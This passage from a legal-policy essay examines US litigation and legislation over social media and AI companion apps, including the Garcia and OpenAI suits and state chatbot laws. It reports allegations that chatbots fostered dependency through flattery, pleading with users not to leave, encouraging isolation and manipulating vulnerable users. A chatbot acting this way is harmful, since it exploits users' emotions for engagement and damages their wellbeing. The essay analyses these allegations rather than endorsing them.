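A juror could have answered yes to all seven questions while doubting that social media addiction exists. They needed only to believe that careless design had kept a girl online in a way that made her anxious and depressed. Press reports can give a different impression. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) describes a finding that the companies' designs "fostered addictive use". That was the plaintiff's theory, and many of the jurors may have believed it, but the verdict did not require them to.

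### The appeals and the second trial

On 9 June 2026 Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found ample evidence for the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*, a statement from K.G.M.'s lawyers, says she also rejected the companies' arguments about causation.

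ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July, and Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) says YouTube did too. In MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, a Meta spokesperson predicted a reversal under the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. If Meta wins on either ground, K.G.M. could lose her award without any appeal judge considering whether her addiction was a genuine disorder.

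A second verdict has been slow to come. The next plaintiff, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., had already settled with Google, TikTok and Snap. In July, days before jury selection, he dropped his claims against Meta without payment, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*. Another case, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection. Meta then settled, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, leaving only Snap to face trial. Lawyers use these bellwether cases to judge what thousands of similar claims are worth, but one verdict by ten votes to two, one withdrawal and several settlements give little basis for predicting the rest.

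### Experts in the federal cases

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal cases in northern California, including suits by school districts and states. She has also let the plaintiffs call most of the experts they wanted. In February 2026 she refused to exclude six experts on the disruption and costs that social media allegedly causes in schools, according to Law360's litigation tracker, *In re*. In July, Law360 reported that she had admitted a damages expert for a coalition of 29 states.

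The judge was stricter with the companies. On 30 March she barred them from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). The ruling was in a school district's case due for trial in June. Courts may therefore scrutinise a company's expert testimony that its product is safe as closely as a plaintiff's expert testimony that it is addictive.

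Defence lawyers think she admitted too much expert testimony. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) summarises an article by three of the firm's attorneys, who argue that she left questions of reliability to the jury that the 2023 amendments require a judge to decide. They contrast her approach with recent decisions in which federal courts closely checked whether experts had applied their methods reliably, and excluded them. The firm advises defence counsel, so its view is partisan, but the contrast shows that the same expert might be allowed to testify before one federal judge and not another.

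### Whether unaccepted science is unreliable science

The companies' objection concerns causation as well as the lack of an entry in a diagnostic manual. Researchers cannot show that a product causes a condition until they agree on who has it. If one study counts heavy users, another counts people who have tried and failed to stop, and a third counts anyone who feels distressed, their combined results do not show that social media causes any one of these problems. An expert who calls all three "addiction" makes the evidence look more unified than it is.

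Psychiatrists are slow to decide whether a condition is a disorder, as the years of argument over gaming disorder showed. In a trial, twelve jurors with no training in the subject decide instead. When a Stanford professor of addiction medicine tells them that something is an addiction, they may assume that her profession agrees. "Excited delirium" shows the danger of officials relying on a label that doctors later reject.

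The companies could also cite a 2024 report in which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. One of the plaintiffs' own experts, the neuroscientist Eva Telzer, had co-authored a 2025 paper that called the links between social media and adolescents' well-being inconclusive. In the companies' view, a judge who admits such experts lets a jury decide a question that scientists have not settled.

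The plaintiffs reply that tort law compensates people for wrongful injuries, not for diagnoses. K.G.M. complained of anxiety, depression and insecurity, and used "addiction" to explain how the apps had led to them. Kuhl points out that California juries can award damages for emotional distress without hearing any expert on it. Juries already separate overlapping causes of distress, for example when someone was wrongly dismissed while getting divorced.

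US federal courts also do not require expert evidence to be generally accepted before they treat it as reliable. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 1993, although judges may still consider general acceptance. If plaintiffs had to wait for the next edition of the DSM to recognise their condition, a company could harm people for a decade before anyone could sue.

The reply is right on the main point, that a plaintiff who has lost sleep, work or friends has been injured whether or not psychiatrists have named the pattern of use that caused those losses. It is less convincing as a defence of the word "addiction", because an expert could tell the jury that certain features make it hard to stop using the AI, and that people who cannot stop tend to become depressed, without suggesting that the profession recognises a disorder. The plaintiffs would lose a powerful word, but the jury would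 still have to answer the same questions on the verdict form.

A recognised diagnosis could make some cases harder to win. In federal litigation over acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy, the plaintiffs claimed two specific conditions, autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The judge excluded their experts, partly because they had analysed the two together with other developmental disorders. Kuhl distinguished that case because the social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of mental and emotional harm. If K.G.M. had claimed one official disorder, the companies could have asked for evidence about that disorder. If its criteria resembled those for gaming disorder, they could also have argued that she did not meet them.

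### What this suggests for AI attachment

If other courts follow Kuhl, User B could sue the maker of a companion app without a diagnosis of AI addiction. B would have to prove that the company was negligent and that its negligence was a substantial factor in the lost friendships and missed work. User A, strongly attached but unharmed, would have nothing to claim for. A court would in effect combine two of the approaches to AI attachment, judging the user's situation by harm and the company's conduct by the app's design.

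General causation would probably be B's biggest problem. The experts in the social media cases could draw on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and on experiments in which people felt less lonely and depressed after giving up or cutting down on social media for at least two weeks. There is much less research on companions, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial the chatbot's design increased attachment without detectable harm to health.

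Under *Garner*, an expert can testify even if the field of research is young, but could still fail for other reasons. An expert who relied only on Folk and Dunn's exploratory finding about isolation, and left out Kirk's trial, would repeat the mistake of the diabetes expert in *Onglyza*. A psychiatrist who had treated a dozen patients like B but had not studied the research would be in Rubaek's position.

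A careful expert could combine Kirk's trial with the experiments on goodbyes and the longer surveys of companion users, but would have to admit that no trial has measured lost jobs or failed courses. Judge Kuhl might well let the expert testify and leave those gaps to cross-examination, but a judge who read Rule 702 as the Hollingsworth attorneys do could decide that the gaps were too large to admit the testimony.

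B's case would be easier than K.G.M.'s in another respect. Much of the argument over social media was about whether the harm came from the platforms' design or from other people's posts, for which Section 230 protects the companies. Bagot could not name a study in which people saw the same posts with different features. A companion's replies come from the company's own model, so B could rely on what the chatbot said as well as on the features around it. The line between the company's content and users' content is less clear on Character.AI, where users create many of the characters, and a company might still argue that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects the replies.

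The conversations also leave a record. If B tried to say goodbye at 11pm and the companion generated messages pleading for B to stay until 2am, the jury could read the exchange and check its date against B's attendance at work. That would be strong evidence of specific causation, and B would not need a psychiatrist to explain the messages.

The record could also help the company. It might show that B was already avoiding friends before downloading the app, or that the companion kept telling B to call them. If someone confides in a companion every night, the messages they wrote before they thought of suing may be the defence's best evidence. Other causes are already contested in the social media cases. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes.

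## What duty of care companies owe to attached users

Even if the chat record supports B, B can recover damages only by proving both that the app did harm and that its maker was careless or sold something defective. American judges have only begun to work out what "careless" and "defective" mean when people become attached to a chatbot.

### Negligence and product liability

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things. For B they might look like this:

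1. **Duty:** the company had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in B's position.
2. **Breach:** it did less than a reasonable company would have done. Perhaps it trained the companion to plead with departing users and never checked how they fared.
3. **Causation:** B would have kept the job and the friends if the company had taken proper care.
4. **Damage:** B lost something the law compensates, such as wages.

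Strict product liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. B would have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If a company tested its companion thoroughly and still missed a danger, it would have a good defence to negligence but could be liable for a defective design.

Plaintiffs usually bring claims over a product's design together with claims over missing warnings. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, bring both kinds of claim over ChatGPT, each under strict liability and negligence. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Courts in some states also ask whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits.

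The first test gives an odd result for companions, since a general assistant that behaves like a jealous partner could be easier to call defective than a product sold as one. Someone who picks a character called "possessive boyfriend" expects possessiveness, while someone who opens a general assistant for help with homework does not expect it to come between them and their family. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, allege roughly that about ChatGPT. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, the complaint describes a successful student who began using ChatGPT for homework, and alleges that it later encouraged him to isolate himself from other people. Weighing risks against benefits avoids this oddity, but then a court has to put a value on the comfort people get from a companion.

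### What the court decided in *Garcia*

The most important ruling on a companion app so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. By her account, he became addicted to the app within a couple of months and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of its characters. He withdrew to his room, left the basketball team and fell behind at school. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but did not know about Character.AI and attributed his problems to social media.

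The companies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so in her order of May 2025 Conway decided whether the claims would be legally valid if Garcia could prove her allegations. She did not rule on whether the app caused Sewell's death.

Garcia first argued that the company had a special responsibility for her son because it controlled its app, which she said targeted minors. Conway found no authority for this. In Florida, a duty to prevent someone's suicide can arise from custody over the person, such as a hospital has over a patient, and the company did not have custody of Sewell. Conway did accept a broader argument. By releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk of harm that they could control, so they had to reduce the risk or make sure that sufficient precautions protected people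 from it. This duty does not depend on a diagnosis or on knowing that a particular user is in trouble. It also does not specify which precautions would be enough.

The defendants argued against strict liability by saying that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Conway treated it as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia's objections to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. Her design claims were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering to convey nerves.

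The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech ruled out every claim. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining what made a language model's words expressive. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and, with Garcia's agreement, all claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet.

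The law professor Eric Goldman attacked most of this in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He finds it obvious that words strung together are speech, whoever the speaker is. He also thinks an app's defects can't be separated from its expression, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app expresses. He points to *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users, partly because "addictive" seemed to be another word for engaging.

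Goldman's objection is strong for some features and weak for others. When a companion pleads with B to stay, the plea consists of words, but the company may also have chosen to train the model to delay users' departures. A missing age check or report button is much easier to separate from what the chatbot says. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes the order as part of a wider trend of courts extending the focus on design from social media to AI systems.

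### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, with 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeal court will therefore review Conway's reasoning in this case, and it remains undecided whether the app was defective and whether it contributed to Sewell's death. The television station KION reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available.

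Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would disable chat for users under 18, according to Newswav's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot*. With a ban, the company did not have to judge which teenagers were unwell. But the ban also took companions away from teenagers who were doing fine, and it left the product unchanged for adults.

A year later, on 12 October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. In its filing, the company blamed the high cost of developing AI entertainment, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

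Two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the business or its data would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. The app has had more than 20 million monthly users, many of whom confided in it, so the concern about data is understandable.

The bankruptcy shows that a duty of care enforced only through lawsuits for compensation protects users poorly if the company runs out of money. A person with a claim against a bankrupt company usually has to join its other creditors and may recover little, while the technology can pass to a new owner.

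### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the litigation now concerns ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought twelve California cases together in the Superior Court of California in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordination proceeding no. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and the shared legal questions, but it is not a ruling on who is right.

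The petition for coordination alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster "harmful psychological dependency". It lists a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy (flattery and agreement), pressure to prolong the conversation, and round-the-clock availability that can replace other people. Contented users also value these features, except for the pressure to keep talking. The plaintiffs will have to show that the combination was unreasonable, or that OpenAI could have offered the same help with less risk.

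In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expects to join the proceeding. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic, and both are recovering. According to all three complaints, ChatGPT exploited a vulnerability to create dependency. In Hill's case, the vulnerability was a longing much like Ms. A's to communicate with a loved one who had died.

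In April, a federal judge refused to pause a case about Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide while a state court considers, in a separate case, whether ChatGPT contributed to his killing of his mother, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. Florida alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, as Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were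 safe when they were not. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency.

A deception claim suits a state better than a negligence claim because the state can focus on what OpenAI knew and what it told the public, without having to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's breakdown. Dependency then matters as a risk that OpenAI allegedly concealed, whether or not psychiatrists would call it an addiction.

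OpenAI says it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, according to Bernard and Hendrix. It was more combative in the Raine case, where it called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI cited more than 100 times the chatbot directed Adam to seek help, and his own statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the company also blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", and cited terms that require teenagers to have a parent's consent.

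A jury could see the referrals as evidence that OpenAI took reasonable precautions, or that its software repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations went on. Which reading is more persuasive depends on what the company should have done besides referring him to help.

By late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for harm to a user. So far, courts have decided which claims may proceed and where.

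### What each approach asks of a company

If the law recognised an addiction to AI, companion apps would resemble gambling or alcohol, which are known to be dangerous and to which anyone might become addicted. The natural precautions would be warnings and limits for all users. If the law focused on impairment instead, a company would have to look for users whose lives are getting worse and intervene. If the law located the fault in the design, the company would have to test features before release and leave out the dangerous ones.

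These duties would have very different effects on A, who chats for four hours a night and is well, and B, who chats for 40 minutes and is missing work.

| Basis of the duty | What the company does | Effect on A | Effect on B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Warns all users and limits their time | Loses part of a harmless evening | Never reaches a two-hour limit | Restricts many people who are fine |
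| Impairment | Monitors each user and steps in | None, unless the system mistakes devotion for harm | Gets help if the chats reveal the missed work | Privacy, false alarms and missed cases |
| Design | Removes harmful features before release | Keeps the companion, without the pleading | Can leave more easily, but may still return | Misses harm from the features that remain |

Warnings cost companies little and require no surveillance, but they may do little for B. As Conway explained in her order, under Florida law a plaintiff who did not read a warning, or who already knew the risks, cannot blame the injury on a failure to warn. B has tried to stop three times, so B evidently knows there is a problem. A warning might do more for a child, because a parent can act on it. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

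One measure borrowed from gambling would suit B better. Many casinos let customers ban themselves, and a companion app could likewise let users lock their own accounts for a month, with no way to unlock them early. The company would not have to identify B, because B would choose the lock and A would never use it.

Monitoring individuals is the only one of the three that directly targets people in B's position, but it is also the most intrusive. The company would have to search intimate conversations for signs of problems with work, health or marriage. On an app with 20 million users, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of unaffected users would flag about 200,000 people. It would still miss B if B talked about films and never mentioned the job.

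In Sewell's case, as his mother describes it, his parents and therapist could see him withdrawing and falling behind at school, but did not know about the app. The company had his messages but not his school reports. Better monitoring of the messages might have revealed something, though a therapist who had asked about chatbots could have connected his decline to the app without any surveillance.

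Intervening well is also difficult. If the company abruptly closes B's account, it may cause the kind of grief that Sofia felt when an update changed Stevie. It could instead ask B about sleep and work, encourage contact with friends, or make the companion less insistent. A company that commits to monitoring its users would also find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, facing a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, a defence that would be weaker if the law required it to monitor its users.

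A duty about design avoids most of these difficulties, since the company can test a product on simulated users without reading real conversations. But it can still intrude on privacy. Garcia's complaint treats the lack of age checks as a defect, and a company that wants reliable checks may have to collect identity documents or face scans. A design duty also won't prevent every injury. If B returns each night because the companion is warm and remembers everything, removing the manipulative goodbyes will make it easier for B to leave but may not get B back to work.

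Companies could combine parts of all three approaches by removing manipulative features for everyone, offering the lock to anyone who wants it, and limiting automatic monitoring to emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed case. B's lost friendships would then be mostly a matter for B and a clinician. This would leave some people unprotected, but the alternative is for companies to assess the private lives of millions of people.

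### Whether measuring reliance creates liability

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users may show heightened attachment. Plaintiffs can argue that a company that counts its attached users cannot claim that harm to them was unforeseeable.

The argument is only partly right, because attachment is not an injury. A company can know that a million people are attached to its chatbot without knowing that it has hurt any of them. The argument is much stronger if the company also measures lost sleep or missed work, or finds that users deteriorate after a particular update. OpenAI published its figure in October 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of what the company knew when earlier users were harmed, though someone injured in 2027 could make better use of it.

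Ignorance is not a complete defence, because negligence depends on what a company should have known as well as what it did know. The jury in K.G.M.'s case had to decide both points about Instagram. A maker of AI companions that never examined their effects could lose because a reasonable company would have examined them.

Still, written evidence can make a company's position worse. Google employees had raised concerns in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into a language model's words. In the *Garcia* order, Conway decided that Garcia's allegations could support an inference that Google had "actual knowledge" that Character.AI's maker was distributing a defective product. Goldman points out that Conway could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done since then to fix the problem. An early warning from staff can therefore count against a company long before it can present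 its response. Proof that executives knew of a danger and ignored it can also lead to punitive damages, which a company that never looked for the danger is less likely to face.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to run the study, or not to put the results in an email. US federal rules of evidence reduce a similar problem with repairs. A plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the company was negligent, because firms would otherwise hesitate to make products safer. This protection usually does not cover the research that revealed the danger.

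Legislators could fix this by requiring every large provider to study users' emotional reliance and report what it finds, so that none would gain by avoiding the research. Legislators could also stop plaintiffs from using the mere existence of a study as proof of fault, while still letting them show that a company had ignored its findings.

### Proposals for a duty in statute

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to give chatbot developers and the companies that deploy their models a statutory duty of care. They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors in design, development and operation, test whether their products are safe for minors, and publish the results. No federal law now specifically requires such testing. The group argues that voluntary commitments are too easy to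 abandon because companies profit from engagement. It cites leaked documents describing how Meta trained chatbots to message users first to bring them back.

In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers to a hotline or a professional in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and loss of touch with reality. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a compulsory risk assessment would probably have caught this before release. This is the group's best example, and it is plausible because a tester can check whether a hotline number appears. Unhealthy dependency, which the group also lists among the harms, is much harder to test before release because it develops over months and there is no agreed way to measure it.

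A duty to prevent "reasonably foreseeable" harm could also backfire, above all if legislators extended it to adults. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion every night. His family may sue the company if he deteriorates, but the company probably won't be sued if it closes his account and leaves him lonelier. Given a vague duty and this imbalance in legal risk, the company's safest course is to refuse emotional conversations altogether. Character.AI's lawyers made a related argument in *Garcia*. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, they said a victory for the plaintiff would make the chatbots less engaging and have a chilling effect on the whole young industry.

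The fear is reasonable, even though the company had an interest in raising it. Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and Character.AI's ban on under-18s made no exception for contented users. People who lose a cautious provider may also move to one with fewer safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself warns that teenagers may do this, and lonely adults could too.

The group's proposal avoids part of the problem by covering only minors. It could still affect adults, because a company that cannot tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old has to check everyone's age or treat users as minors when their age is in doubt.

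For adults, a narrower duty would be safer than a general instruction to prevent dependence. It could prohibit specific practices, such as obstructing a user who wants to leave, and protect companies that follow a published testing standard from legal claims over a companion's ordinary warmth. It could also treat the sudden withdrawal of a companion as a foreseeable harm. The company in the example would then have to weigh the risks to the man of continuing the conversations against the risks of ending them, and give him notice and time to adjust before closing his account.

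## How American companion-chatbot laws define the harm

Several states have passed rules against specific practices, but most of these rules protect only minors. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. JCOTS's higher count of 16 states covers chatbot legislation more generally.

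### Age, crisis, feature or condition

A statute can apply because of the user's age, something the user says, something the chatbot does, or the user's condition. Most of the laws combine several of these.

| The law applies because | What someone has to find out | Where this appears |
|---|---|---|
| The user is a minor | The user's age, and often what the company knew about it | Ten of the twelve states, and New York's second law |
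| The user is in a crisis | Whether the user has expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm | All twelve states |
| The chatbot has a certain feature | What the chatbot says or does | Washington, Oregon, New York's second law and California's second law, among others |
| The user has a certain condition | Whether the user is addicted, dependent or impaired | No state |

The California, New York, Washington and Oregon statutes contain no test of addiction or functional impairment, and Tobey and colleagues mention none in the other eight states. Clinical language is rare and concerns other problems. Oregon requires "clinical best practices" for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Tobey and colleagues say Hawaii's is the only other law that refers even indirectly to clinical practice. It requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but so does California's.

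The crisis rules come closest to testing the user's condition, but the trigger is what a person types, and the company does not have to decide whether that person has depression. Some states extend these rules to eating disorders, severe emotional crises or violence towards others. The rules do not cover User B, the adult who misses work and has dropped friends over a companion, unless B also mentions something that triggers them.

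### California's SB 243 and its replacement for minors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet "a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that this may include general assistants and tutors, since the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what it is for. The company that offers the chatbot, which the law calls the operator, has three main duties:

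- **Disclosure:** if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one.
- **Minors:** if the operator knows that a user is under 18, it must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.
- **Crisis:** the operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.

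Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of either the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. According to the law firm ZwillGen, this minimum means that plaintiffs do not have to prove a financial loss.

Suppose a 15-year-old chats for five hours without a reminder and then fails an exam. She would have to prove that the operator knew her age, that it sent no reminder, and that she suffered an injury as a result. Causation would be the hardest to prove, because she might have ignored a reminder. Evidence of anxiety or lost sleep would help prove her injury, but she would not need a diagnosis.

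B would probably have no claim under SB 243. B has always known that the companion is software and has never mentioned suicide, so the company can comply with the law while the companion pleads with B every night. B's missed work would be evidence of damage, but B can't recover damages under SB 243 without a violation. B would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability, which SB 243 leaves intact.

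An earlier version of the bill would have banned reward systems that foster "addictive engagement", according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final text omits this ban. The ban would still have concerned the product, and a court could have applied it without finding that any user was an addict.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and replaces them with much more detailed ones from 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the old break-reminder requirement appears to lapse six months before the new rules begin.

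Under SB 1119, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, reduce those risks and submit to independent audits. By default, a child may chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Like any time limit, these do not protect a teenager who is harmed by using a chatbot for 40 minutes a day.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, praising them excessively or expressing romantic interest. A child who suffers "actual harm" from a violation, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, can sue.

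SB 1119 comes closer than the other California and New York laws to defining psychological injury. It requires operators to assess harms including severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child". This standard excludes passing disappointment and doesn't require a diagnosis. But the children most at risk may already be depressed or isolated, and a company could argue that a reasonable child would have coped. The law would work better if auditors assumed that some reasonable children are lonely.

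### New York's two laws

New York's existing law is article 47 of its General Business Law. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A system must do all three, so a warm chatbot that never asks an unprompted question may fall outside the law. The definition also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the law might not have protected Sofia, who fell in love with the general chatbot she had used for work.

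The law applies to adults as well as children who use the companions it covers. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation (though not more than once a day) and every three hours after that.

Only New York's attorney general can enforce article 47, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). She has to prove that the product is an AI companion and that the crisis protocol or the notices were missing or inadequate, but not that a user was injured. A user's messages about suicide could show that a protocol had failed, but evidence of attachment or impairment would be irrelevant.

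The second law is far more ambitious. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), also known as S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors:

1. Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel emotions.
2. Implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority.
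3. Presenting replies as the chatbot's own opinions or as emotional appeals.
4. Flattery or sycophancy.
5. Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions.
6. Using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before.
7. Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature.
8. Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation.
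9. Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help.
11. Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails.
12. Sexually explicit material.

Items 9, 10 and 12 describe recognisable dangers to a child. Most of the others describe companionship itself, and two of them, memory and unprompted emotional questions, are part of article 47's definition of a companion. New York has in effect outlawed the relationship for minors, whether or not it harms them. The evidence for this is limited, since Kirk and colleagues detected no damage to adults' health and no comparable trial has tested minors.

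The attorney general must prove that an operator provided one of these features to a user in New York. The law's stated protection covers users whom the operator actually knows to be minors, but the law also forbids the features for everyone else until the operator has checked their age by an approved method. The Business Council of New York State objects in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that these two standards conflict. In practice, the age check matters more, because an operator that never checks can break the law without knowing that any user is a child.

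A violation can cost up to $25,000. The state can also recover damages, and a user's lost sleep or depression could affect the amount. But whether there is a violation does not depend on the user's mental state. The ban on deception covers even outputs that would fool only "credulous and unthinking minors", whereas California's test is harm to a reasonable child.

Some of the prohibitions are hard to apply. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection nonprofit. "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday, the rule on old information may prevent the chatbot from warning the child. The law also covers a feature that appears "at any point" in a conversation, so it is unclear whether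 one unexpected reply violates it.

### Manipulative engagement in Washington and Oregon

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closer to separating warmth from manipulation. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, or directs the chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures against techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship. The law gives eight examples:

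- prompting a child to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romance
- feigning distress, loneliness or guilt when a child wants to leave
- promoting isolation, exclusive reliance or similar forms of "inappropriate emotional dependence"
- encouraging a child to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
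- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

The law does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence," though it sounds like a clinical term. The phrase describes what the chatbot's replies promote, so the state does not have to find a child who has become dependent. A message such as "your friends don't understand you like I do" could be enough if the company had designed its chatbot to send such messages. If the message were a rare accident, the company could respond that it had taken reasonable measures.

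A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can act without proving that anyone suffered harm, but private plaintiffs can recover under that act only for injuries to "business or property". Parents could probably seek the return of subscription fees but not compensation for their daughter's depression, even if a psychiatrist had diagnosed it. They would have to claim for that under ordinary tort law.

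The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is more generous to injured users. A plaintiff can sue over a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact" and recover at least $1,000 per violation. Operators' duties towards minors also begin earlier, when an operator has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor. Repeated mentions of being in seventh grade, for example, could give an operator that reason.

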